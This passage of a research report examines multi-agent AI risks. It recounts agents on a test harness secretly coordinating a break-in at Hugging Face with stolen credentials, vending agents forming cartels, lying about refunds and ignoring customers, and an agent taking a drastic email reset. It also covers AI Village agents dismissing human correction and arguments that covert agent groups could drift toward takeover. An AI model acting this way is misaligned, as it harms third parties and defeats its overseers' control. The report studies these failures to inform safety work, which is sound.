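In the Anthropic experiments, the researchers chose the groups and created the situations that led to conflict or collusion. But nobody planned the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face, the AI model platform, in July 2026.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can use a given flaw to break into software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

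Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that for about 30% to 40% of the targets, the specified flaw can't be used to break in. Wijk and colleagues say this was unintentional. Agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and those on the message board hoped Hugging Face would have information about how the test was scored. On 11 July, they began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

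Wijk and colleagues judged that the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others specialised in parts of the attack or built tools that everyone could use. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others. An agent working only on its own task would have had no reason to do this. The group still had the coordination problems that smaller teams have, and agents sometimes interfered with one another's work.

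Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting machines at Hugging Face, but kept using stolen login details. As in the groups Shen and colleagues studied, the rest could carry on when one member refused.

Agents sometimes restrained one another. One agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset and asked the others whether it should. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent didn't send the email. But no agent tried to alert a person to the attack, and the investigators found at most six that considered reporting other agents' misconduct.

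The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that these agents made mistakes, and they can't rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, deliberately deceived them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say they have noted any omission important to their conclusions.

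### Did the group make its members worse?

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. The group may have led agents to do something they would not have done alone, or agents that were already misbehaving may have gathered on the message board.

The second explanation has some support, because agents didn't reach the board at random. They usually found it while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, and only a small share of the agents OpenAI started took part. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents were willing to attack another company to complete their task. If the board attracted all 1,000 of them and 200 others, 83% of its members would be willing to attack before reading any messages.

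Some agents' reasoning suggests that the group did influence them. One recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, noting "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents also pressured reluctant members to go through with risky experiments. In an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of work, and 21 mentioned helping others. But 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, which they could have wanted without the group. The investigators didn't check this analysis closely, and an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

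The group may also have given agents the means to attack without making them more willing. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share then rose rapidly to over 90%. Some of the agents that joined in later may have been willing all along but lacked a working method.

Before this group formed, training may also have inclined the agents to follow requests from other agents. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and one researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

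Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving agents the same impossible tasks in a simulated environment and randomly choosing what each agent sees. Some would see nothing from other agents, some would see only a working method of attack, and some would see both the method and messages from agents already using it. The table shows how many agents we would expect to attack under each explanation.

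| Explanation | Nothing from others | Method only | Method and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already willing and able to attack | Many | Many | Many |
| Willing, but without a method | Few | Many | Many |
| Willing only once others take part | Few | Few | Many |

The result would probably be a mixture. Repeating the experiment with solvable tasks would show how much the impossible ones contributed. The existing transcripts may also show whether an agent tried to attack systems outside its task before it first read the board. This would be weaker evidence, because agents that found the board early may differ from those that found it late.

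Shen and colleagues tested the same model alone and in groups on the same tasks, which avoids the problem of selection. Their experiments show that a group can make behaviour worse, but the agents had assigned roles and a business goal, so the cause may have been different from anything that happened on the message board.

If the agents were already willing to attack, OpenAI could have found this out by giving single agents an impossible task and a simulated way to break into another company. Such a test would not have revealed the problem if the agents became willing only because others were taking part.

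## How deployed agents shape the agents that come after them

Agents also influence which agents people will use a year from now. Operators run more copies of the agents that seem to serve them well. Developers train new models on text that earlier agents wrote, and sometimes on tasks where agents interact. Over months, this loop can affect the next model's weights.

### Which agents get copied

A variant is any version of an agent that someone can choose over another, such as one with a different model or different instructions. A variant's share of all running copies grows when people copy it more than average:

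new share = old share × (the variant's growth factor / the average growth factor)

Suppose a variant starts with 1% of all copies, so there is one copy of it for every 99 others. If people copy it 10% more than the others each month, this ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 a month. The variant reaches half the population when the ratio has grown 99-fold, which takes about 48 months. If people copy it twice as much as the others, it reaches half in less than seven months.

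| Months | Share if copied 10% more | Share if copied twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 39% |
| 12 | 3.1% | 98% |
| 24 | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 48 | 49.5% | over 99.9% |

A 10% advantage is easy to overlook during the first year, and few models stay in use long enough for it to matter. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5 only eight weeks after Claude Opus 4.8. Small advantages are more likely to add up in things that carry over from one model to the next, such as a popular set of instructions or a training method.

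Developers select which version of a model to release, and operators and users select which agents to run or pay for. Agents can also select models, such as when they choose one for a subagent. In Palisade Research's tests, for example, Claude agents installed Qwen on the computers they broke into. Qwen spread because anyone can copy it, which is unrelated to its safety.

The agents people copy aren't necessarily safe either. Suppose one customer-service agent pays every valid refund and earns its shop $1,000 a month, while another ignores some refund requests and earns $1,100. If shops add copies in proportion to earnings, the second agent gains the 10% advantage in the table, even if no shop owner wants to cheat customers. Selection favours safe agents when the harm an agent does also loses money for the people who choose it. For example, if ignored customers took $150 of business elsewhere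 each month, the second agent would earn only $950, and the first would spread faster.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied selection over several generations. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the agents formed random pairs in which one could give units to the other, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave. If a donor with 10 units gives 5 to a partner with 10, the pair's total rises from 20 to 25, but the donor is left with 5.

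The best-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies. Only these written strategies changed, while the models' weights stayed the same. Donors received information about the recipient's past behaviour, so they could refuse to give to agents that gave little. This could offset the advantage that stingy agents would otherwise have in selection from keeping more in any one round.

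Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which scored higher than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs with the same model. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but the experiment shows that the same selection rule can lead to very different levels of cooperation.

### Learning to do business among other agents

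A simulated market is a more recent example of a conflict between earning money and behaving well. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. In a related test, Vending-Bench Arena, agents compete and can message one another.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, partly explains this behaviour. Opus 4.7 had received training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

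Anderson writes that the lying, cartels, threats and refusals to pay refunds then disappeared. Most of this behaviour did, but Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, agreed to the deal anyway and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened competitors with a price war if they broke an agreement. Anthropic's account mentions dishonesty but not cartels, and says that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour seen in earlier models.

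Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much the removed training contributed. A better test would compare two versions of one model, trained identically except for the business training. Anthropic monitors how its training environments affect behaviour and may have such evidence, but the system card gives no figures for this effect. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation. When it turned down an unethical plan, it usually reasoned about the possible penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reasoned about ethics.

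The better-behaved model earned less:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7's final balance | Opus 4.8's final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and paid honest ones about twice as much. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's weaker results to these problems. But the removed training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.8 also wrote about five times as much reasoning at the highest setting. Its context therefore had to be condensed more often, which may have removed information about earlier events.

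An operator who looked only at the balances would have chosen Opus 4.7. Anthropic accepted worse business results in exchange for better behaviour, and said it was working on training that would improve business skills without the dishonesty.

The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later, describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 seemed able to recognise a legal limit and then work around it when there was still money to be made. Over six runs in the competitive market, Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring customers' refund emails would save money with no clear penalty. These results don't show what caused the behaviour, which could come from business training or from a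 more general habit of pursuing a goal at others' expense.

Bad behaviour wasn't necessary for success, however. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds in the same competitive test and still won.

Training agents to cooperate can cause problems. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes its agents learned to defer to one another partly because it had trained them to work as subagents. Deference is useful when the agent assigning the work has a legitimate task, but it may also have made agents more willing to join the attack on Hugging Face.

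Developers may also reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a team. Suppose two agents do equal work, but one spends a tenth of its time making its share look larger. If the grader gives it 60% of the credit, training reinforces the exaggeration even though the team got less done. Anderson expects such training to encourage free-riding and false claims of credit, but presents no experiment that tests this.

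### Learning from text that earlier models wrote

Agents also influence later models through the web pages, code and reviews they write, which developers may use as training data. If each model learned only from the previous model's output, errors could build up from one generation to the next, a problem researchers call model collapse.

Part of the problem is that rare subjects can drop out of the training text by chance. Suppose a model mentions a rare bird on an average of one page in 1,000, and a developer trains a new model on 1,000 of those pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the bird. If so, the new model learns nothing about it, and neither will any later model trained only on text from this line of models. Rare subjects disappear in this way while common ones remain, so the text becomes less varied over time.

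In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can deteriorate when each generation is trained on text from the one before. They started with a small model trained on Wikipedia articles. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The model deteriorated much less when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round.

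Developers don't usually throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in every generation with adding new data to the old. They worked out the result for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If *E* is the error of the first model, then after *n* generations

error when replacing data = *nE*

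error when adding data ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × *E*

After ten generations, the first error is 10*E* and the second is at most 1.55*E*. The second never exceeds about 1.65*E*, however many generations follow, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch, for example, is a tenth of the data, so its random errors have a tenth of the weight and add only a hundredth as much to the squared error. The researchers found a similar pattern in experiments with small language models.

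A bounded error can still be a problem. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves for a similar simple model that if even 1% of the data is synthetic (model-generated), adding more data of the same mixture may eventually stop improving the result. The two findings are compatible, since an error can stay small and still stop falling. Human text also remains necessary for information about anything new, because an archive from 2020 contains nothing about events in 2026.

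By 2026, the extreme form of collapse looks unlikely for leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that the training data included public web text and synthetic data from other models, and that the model's knowledge extends to May 2026. By then, people had been publishing chatbot text for more than three years. Anthropic still reports that Opus 5 is substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 in all areas. Developers can choose which synthetic data to use, for example by keeping only programs that pass their tests, whereas each of Shumailov and colleagues' models learned from whatever the previous one wrote.

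A slower loss of variety is harder to rule out. Most benchmarks count correct answers, so a model could score higher while its writing became less varied. Anthropic's agents repeatedly gave their short stories the same title, which might be a sign of such a loss. But the repetition could also come from the later stage of training, when developers reward a model for answers people prefer.

Filtering the training data helps with some of this. Anthropic uses classifiers to sort the data and removes duplicates, so 10,000 identical copies of a false claim might count only once. If 10,000 agents each put the claim in their own words, many more versions could get through. A later model might then treat the claim as well supported, although all the pages stem from one mistake.

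### Records of agents' misconduct

Training data can also include descriptions of AI agents behaving badly. Anderson thinks the Hugging Face incident will almost certainly appear in future training data. A model might learn from such records that AI agents secretly band together, and then do so itself. Anderson calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. Anderson doesn't expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks the tendency could grow over several model generations if such incidents kept happening.

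Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) describes a similar case on a small scale, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios in an earlier experiment on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic attributed this to transcripts resembling that experiment in the training data, and largely corrected the problem with further training. The case shows that a model can pick up the contents of such transcripts, but not that reading about an attack makes an agent more likely to carry one out.

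Being rewarded for misconduct probably shapes an agent more than reading about it does. According to Anderson, at least some OpenAI models interacted with the group of agents during training. If an agent finds an answer on a hidden message board and gets a higher score for it, training directly reinforces using the board.

A developer can filter out news reports and transcripts, but earlier agents may still influence later models through data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on these lists and over 60% of the time afterwards. The effect appeared only when both models started with the same or very similar weights. This limits where the effect can occur, but developers often use one of their own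 models to produce training data for another.

### Do misbehaving groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. The argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how agent swarms could indirectly lead to an AI takeover. Anderson's version has three steps: formation, drift and selection.

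Groups of agents form when some agents look for help. An ambitious goal takes more computing power and access than one agent usually has, so an agent with such a goal is more likely to get stuck and try to recruit others. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has an ambitious goal and always gets stuck, while the others get stuck on 30% of their tasks. Then about 0.3% of the agents looking for help have ambitious goals. If better models get stuck on only 1% of ordinary tasks, but agents with ambitious goals still always get stuck, that share rises to about 9%.

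The number of ambitious agents is the same in both cases. Their share rises only because other agents need help less often, which may not happen if developers give better models harder tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for others after getting stuck, as Anderson's argument predicts, but they were stuck on narrow tasks. Many of these tasks were impossible, so a more capable model would also have got stuck.

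Drift is a change in a group's goals after the group forms. Anderson argues that if some agents acquire more ambitious goals, they will want more influence and try harder to spread those goals. But trying harder isn't enough if other agents reject the goals. An agent that approaches ten others and persuades 5% of them wins over 0.5 agents on average, so its goal dies out. An agent that approaches three and persuades half of them wins over 1.5, so a modest goal can spread further with less effort.

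Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt this step. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread on fewer models than harmless beliefs did, and agents often softened extreme messages when retelling them. The agents in the AI Village, however, kept adding to their scavenger hunt until it failed, even though the project wasn't malicious. According to Anderson, the group that attacked Hugging Face kept to its unambitious goal of getting the answers to its tests. This counts against drift, but one case isn't enough to tell how often drift happens, and Anderson acknowledges that it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily after accounting for how often agents try to spread them.

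Selection happens when monitoring or chance removes some groups of agents and leaves others. Anderson expects the survivors to be more covert and persistent, and therefore more ambitious. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and agents later set one up again, which is some evidence of persistence. However, copies of the same model given the same impossible tasks might have had the same idea twice. A group can also be very persistent about something as modest as a test score, so persistence doesn't by itself imply ambition.

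Removing groups of agents can increase the share that are dangerous, but it can't by itself increase their number. Suppose there are 990 open groups and 10 dangerous ones that operate covertly, and each month monitors shut down half of the open groups and a tenth of the covert ones. After eight months, about four of each remain. Covert groups have gone from 1% of the total to about half, but their number has fallen from 10 to about four. It grows only if the survivors recruit agents and split into new groups, or if later models learn from them.

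## What tests before release miss, and what can be done

Before releasing an agent, its developer usually has it attempt many tasks and counts how often it does harm. The result describes one agent in the environment as it was on the day of the test.

Suppose a shop tests a customer-service agent on 1,000 invalid refund requests, and the agent refuses them all. An agent that wrongly approved 0.3% of such requests would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so the shop can be fairly confident that its agent's error rate is no higher than 0.3%.

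Three things can then change. The shop may run more copies. At an error rate of 0.3%, one agent handling 100 invalid requests a day makes a mistake about every three days, and 1,000 such agents make about 300 mistakes a day. Other agents may appear, such as those that customers use to ask for refunds. The environment may also change, for example if fraudsters start publishing wordings that have worked.

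If the copies don't affect one another, the shop can use the error rate it measured to work out the effect of running more of them. The other two changes can alter the error rate or how often errors matter, and repeating the original test wouldn't reveal this.

### When the customer is no longer a person

The shop's test probably rests on an unwritten assumption that the agent will deal with a person. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may treat a customer-facing agent as part of a system it fully controls, although some customers use agents too. When they do, the system includes an agent that the company neither runs nor governs.

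The assumption is true at first. A person whose invalid request fails may reword it once and then give up. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, two attempts give a customer about a 0.6% chance of a refund, so 10,000 such customers get about 60 refunds they shouldn't receive.

Then some customers hand the job to agents, which keep trying long after a person would give up. An agent that tries 500 wordings has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. If 5% of the 10,000 customers use one, the number of wrong refunds rises from 60 to about 450. If all 10,000 do, it rises to about 7,800. The shop's agent is no worse than when it was tested, and it would pass the same test again.

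This calculation treats the attempts as independent. An agent that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones, which would lower these figures, but customers' agents could also learn from each refusal.

The shop can't control when its assumption stops being true. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers can start using a personal agent whenever they like, without the approval that a company's risk and compliance staff would require. Once the shop notices the problem, the remedy may be simple. Limiting each account to three attempts brings the chance of a wrong refund back below 1%, but the original test gave the shop no reason to set that limit.

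### Published tests of several agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) published between April 2023 and March 2026. The largest group, with nine benchmarks, focuses mainly on risks from multiple agents. These benchmarks cover collusion, fraud, leaks of private data, and agents that manipulate other agents.

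All nine tests use isolated environments and give the agents a limited set of tools. None gives a group of agents wide authority on live services or measures how failures spread between agents in a system that people already use. Six of the nine measure only harm, not whether the agents did anything useful, so a group that refused every task would look perfectly safe.

Even so, some of these benchmarks have found harm that a test of one agent would miss. Li and colleagues describe SafeAgents, in which attacks on one set of tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator. In another benchmark, AgentLeak, an audit of the agents' final output missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents also leaked data elsewhere, such as in their messages to one another.

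Researchers also haven't settled how to test single agents. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four single-agent benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A developer could therefore choose a benchmark on which its model looks safe.

Developers also publish system cards, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8, which discusses the model's behaviour in Andon Labs' vending tests. A simulated market can reveal lying and price-fixing among a few sellers, but not how thousands of copies of a model would affect a real market. Anthropic described its experiments with groups of up to 80 agents in a research report separate from the system card.

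### Watching agents for weeks

Some researchers have given agents more freedom and time. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents in February using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to a chat server. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave and found at least ten significant security breaches.

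In one case, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent followed these instructions even though the researcher had no authority over it. It had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher had twice approved a more drastic step, it reset its email program. It lost access to its mail and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

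Kozobarich describes a subtler failure from the same study. Two agents correctly rejected an attempt to deceive them, but both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have faked, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. A test that recorded only their decision would have counted this as a success.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen, since a single example is enough to show that one is possible. People prompted most of the agents' actions. The researchers ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, so the results may overstate the danger for users who follow it. The email case involved only one agent, so it is evidence more about agents in general than about groups of them.

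The AI Village has run for much longer. Its agents decide what to add to their memory files after every 40 actions, and they shorten the files when these grow too long. Kozobarich found that when they do this, the agents tend to keep their conclusions and drop their doubts. For example, the agents once asked the charity Heifer International to try a benefits checker they had built, and got a polite rejection that was probably automated. They recorded the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

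A test that ended after one session could have caught the misread email but not the claim it grew into. People's corrections didn't always help either. The agents once spent a day searching for a document they had made up. When people told them it didn't exist, they treated this as an attempt to make them doubt their own memories, and an agent later described the episode in the Village's history as a formative moment. A company that plans to rely on human oversight of a group of agents should therefore test whether the group accepts correction.

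As with the scavenger hunt, there was no comparison group, so these anecdotes show what can happen in one unusual community but not how common it is.

### Finding what causes a problem

Pierucci and colleagues propose a more systematic approach. Researchers choose a risk, state the conditions they think produce it, and build a simulated population with those conditions. If the problem appears, they vary the conditions one at a time, test remedies, and finally compare the results with data from agents in real use.

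The researchers applied this to herding, in which agents choose something because other agents did. Agents browsed a feed of 48 news items in random order and decided which to endorse. In some versions of the experiment, but not all, they could see how many endorsements each item already had. Some of the visible counts were real, and the researchers had made up others.

The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items in the feed. Among these, a visible endorsement made agents more likely to choose an item, but further endorsements made no consistent difference. Agents ignored items far down the feed even when those items seemed very popular.

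Hiding the endorsements would probably do little, because position matters more. Showing each agent the items in its own random order might help more. Each item would then get about 2% of the attention on average, whereas with a shared order the same few items would get nearly all of it. However, the agents would lose any useful ranking.

The experiment is the group's own unpublished work, and its agents had no memory of earlier choices. Agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop also favoured certain positions, which offers some independent support. The herding result still needs to be compared with the behaviour of agents on a real platform, which is the last step of the method.

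### Who is able to act

How people can address these problems depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Why one agent's owner might trust another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | It knows where the agent came from |
| Federated | Several organisations follow shared rules | The shared framework vouches for it |
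| Open | No central authority | Only if it can verify the agent |

In the earlier example of agents that estimate the price of rare shoes, 60 agents drove the price up without limit, but with 30 it would have settled at $250. If one company runs all 60, it can switch half of them off. If 60 sellers each run one agent in an online marketplace, no seller can solve the problem by switching theirs off, because the other 59 would still drive the price up without limit. But the marketplace can set a rule for all of them. If the sellers use separate websites, nobody has the authority to set one, so they would have to agree on a rule voluntarily.

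An organisation's tier depends on where it lets its agents work, and the tier can change without anyone deciding to change it. The shop's refund agent left the singular tier when a customer first sent an agent.

### Limiting numbers

Rate limits cap how often an agent can act, and anyone who runs a service can impose them. In Microsoft Research's test, such limits stopped a malicious request from circulating, but only after all six agents had disclosed private data.

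A fee per refund request would work much like a charge for reading web pages. If each request cost 10 cents, trying 500 wordings would cost $50, which is more than many refunds are worth. The shop could return the fee when it approved a refund, so customers with valid requests wouldn't lose money.

Limits also work only if a website can tell users apart. An agent that opens 100 accounts gets 300 attempts under the shop's limit of three, which gives it about a 59% chance of a wrong refund. And if an agent can go elsewhere, a limit on one website may only move the load to another.

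### Making agents less alike

Running agents on different models reduces correlated failures, as long as the models don't share weaknesses. Reid and colleagues suggest checking which agents share a model, training data or a prompting strategy, especially where one agent evaluates another.

Reid and colleagues also cite an evaluation of over 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time.

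Organisations can also make agents' judgements more independent without buying access to another model. They can have each agent answer before it sees the others' answers, or tell one agent to argue against the majority. These changes reduce the agents' influence on one another, but they don't remove blind spots that all copies of a model share.

In an open market, nobody chooses the overall mix of models. Each company may have good reason to pick the most accurate one, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, even if everyone would be better off with more variety.

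### Changing the links

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose, without mentioning a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the booking agent would see the empty fields and ask for the missing details.

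Such forms require few resources and are easy to check with a program, but they address only some failures. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, so even perfect communication would not have prevented the other two thirds. A form also covers only the information its designer expected. In the hidden-profile task about places of refuge, a form for reporting how well prepared each place was might have had no field for an imminent release of water from a dam.

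An organisation can require its agents to use a particular form for messages, and several organisations can agree on a common one. On the open internet, an agent can only refuse messages that don't meet its own requirements.

Rules about what agents may do together also seem to work better when something outside the agents enforces them. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of their own group studied collusion between agents in simulated markets. Telling the agents not to collude could fail when collusion was profitable, but a system that monitored the market and enforced the rules reduced collusion.

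### Knowing whose agent it is

A company can discipline an employee who breaks its rules, but Reid and colleagues note that deterrents such as dismissal don't work on an agent, whose identity may last only as long as its task. They argue that an identifiable person or organisation should answer for what each agent does.

Each agent would carry a credential that links it to its operator. A website could then apply one limit to all of an operator's agents, however many accounts they opened, and could complain to the operator or ban it. Agents would also need shared or compatible logs, because when an error passes through several agents, each agent's log may show only part of what happened.

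Standards for this are at an early stage. According to Shapira and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security as priorities. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed identity standards and methods for evaluating groups of agents as gaps. They recommend starting with guidance that includes documents from Singapore's government and the Five Eyes countries' security agencies, but this guidance is for organisations governing single agents.

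Credentials would also have drawbacks. They could let websites track what people do through their agents, and small operators might struggle to get them. They would also identify an agent without showing that it is safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen login details, so they would have passed as legitimate users in any check that relied on those details.

### Releasing agents in stages

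A developer could first release a small number of copies of a new agent and measure how they behave as a group before allowing more. Useful measurements would include how many agents fail at the same time, how often a fault passes from one agent to another, and how prices or waiting times change as copies are added.

The shoe market shows how this could give an early warning. The price settles at $125 with 10 agents and at about $167 with 20. In that market, 1 divided by the price falls in a straight line as agents are added, from 0.008 with 10 agents to 0.006 with 20, and it reaches zero at 50, where the price never settles. A developer who understood how the agents affected the price could therefore predict the runaway from a test with 20 of them. Extending the price trend in a straight line would give about $290 for 50 agents, so a developer who did only that would expect no serious trouble.

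Staged release also takes time. In the earlier example of correlated failure, a confusing page appeared on one day in 50. A two-week trial would have a 75% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the developer would need to run the trial for about five months, and by then it might have released a newer model.

A developer can control how many copies of a closed model run, but it loses that control once it publishes the model's weights. Competition also discourages waiting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to society. The case for releasing agents in stages rests mostly on argument so far, since none of the studies above compared it with releasing all the copies at once.

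### Are single-agent controls enough?

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's reasons and can revise their ratings. The experts did not rate multi-agent risks among the five most severe. One wrote that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". In this view, better controls on each deployed system could stop agents from coordinating a cyberattack, and better tools for understanding models could deal with agents that invent their own language.

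This is one anonymous comment, though Saeri and colleagues chose excerpts to reflect views that several experts shared. Others disagreed, and one feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents but depend on them too much to switch them off. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these experts are not proven forecasters and may be more worried than their peers. They also didn't ask the experts which precautions would work.

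Some evidence supports the sceptical expert. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. A more reliable planner would therefore have helped most. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a newer model nearly removed the ethical gap between groups and single agents on two of three kinds of task. Better isolation of each agent might also have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of how the agents influenced one another.

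Other failures come from how agents act together, not from a fault that a developer could find in one agent. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game were trying to maximise profit, as instructed, and a seller tested alone has nobody to collude with. The ten agents that overdrew a shared account each stayed within their own limit of $100. The company could have prevented this with a simple check on the account's balance, but testing one agent would not have shown that the check was needed.
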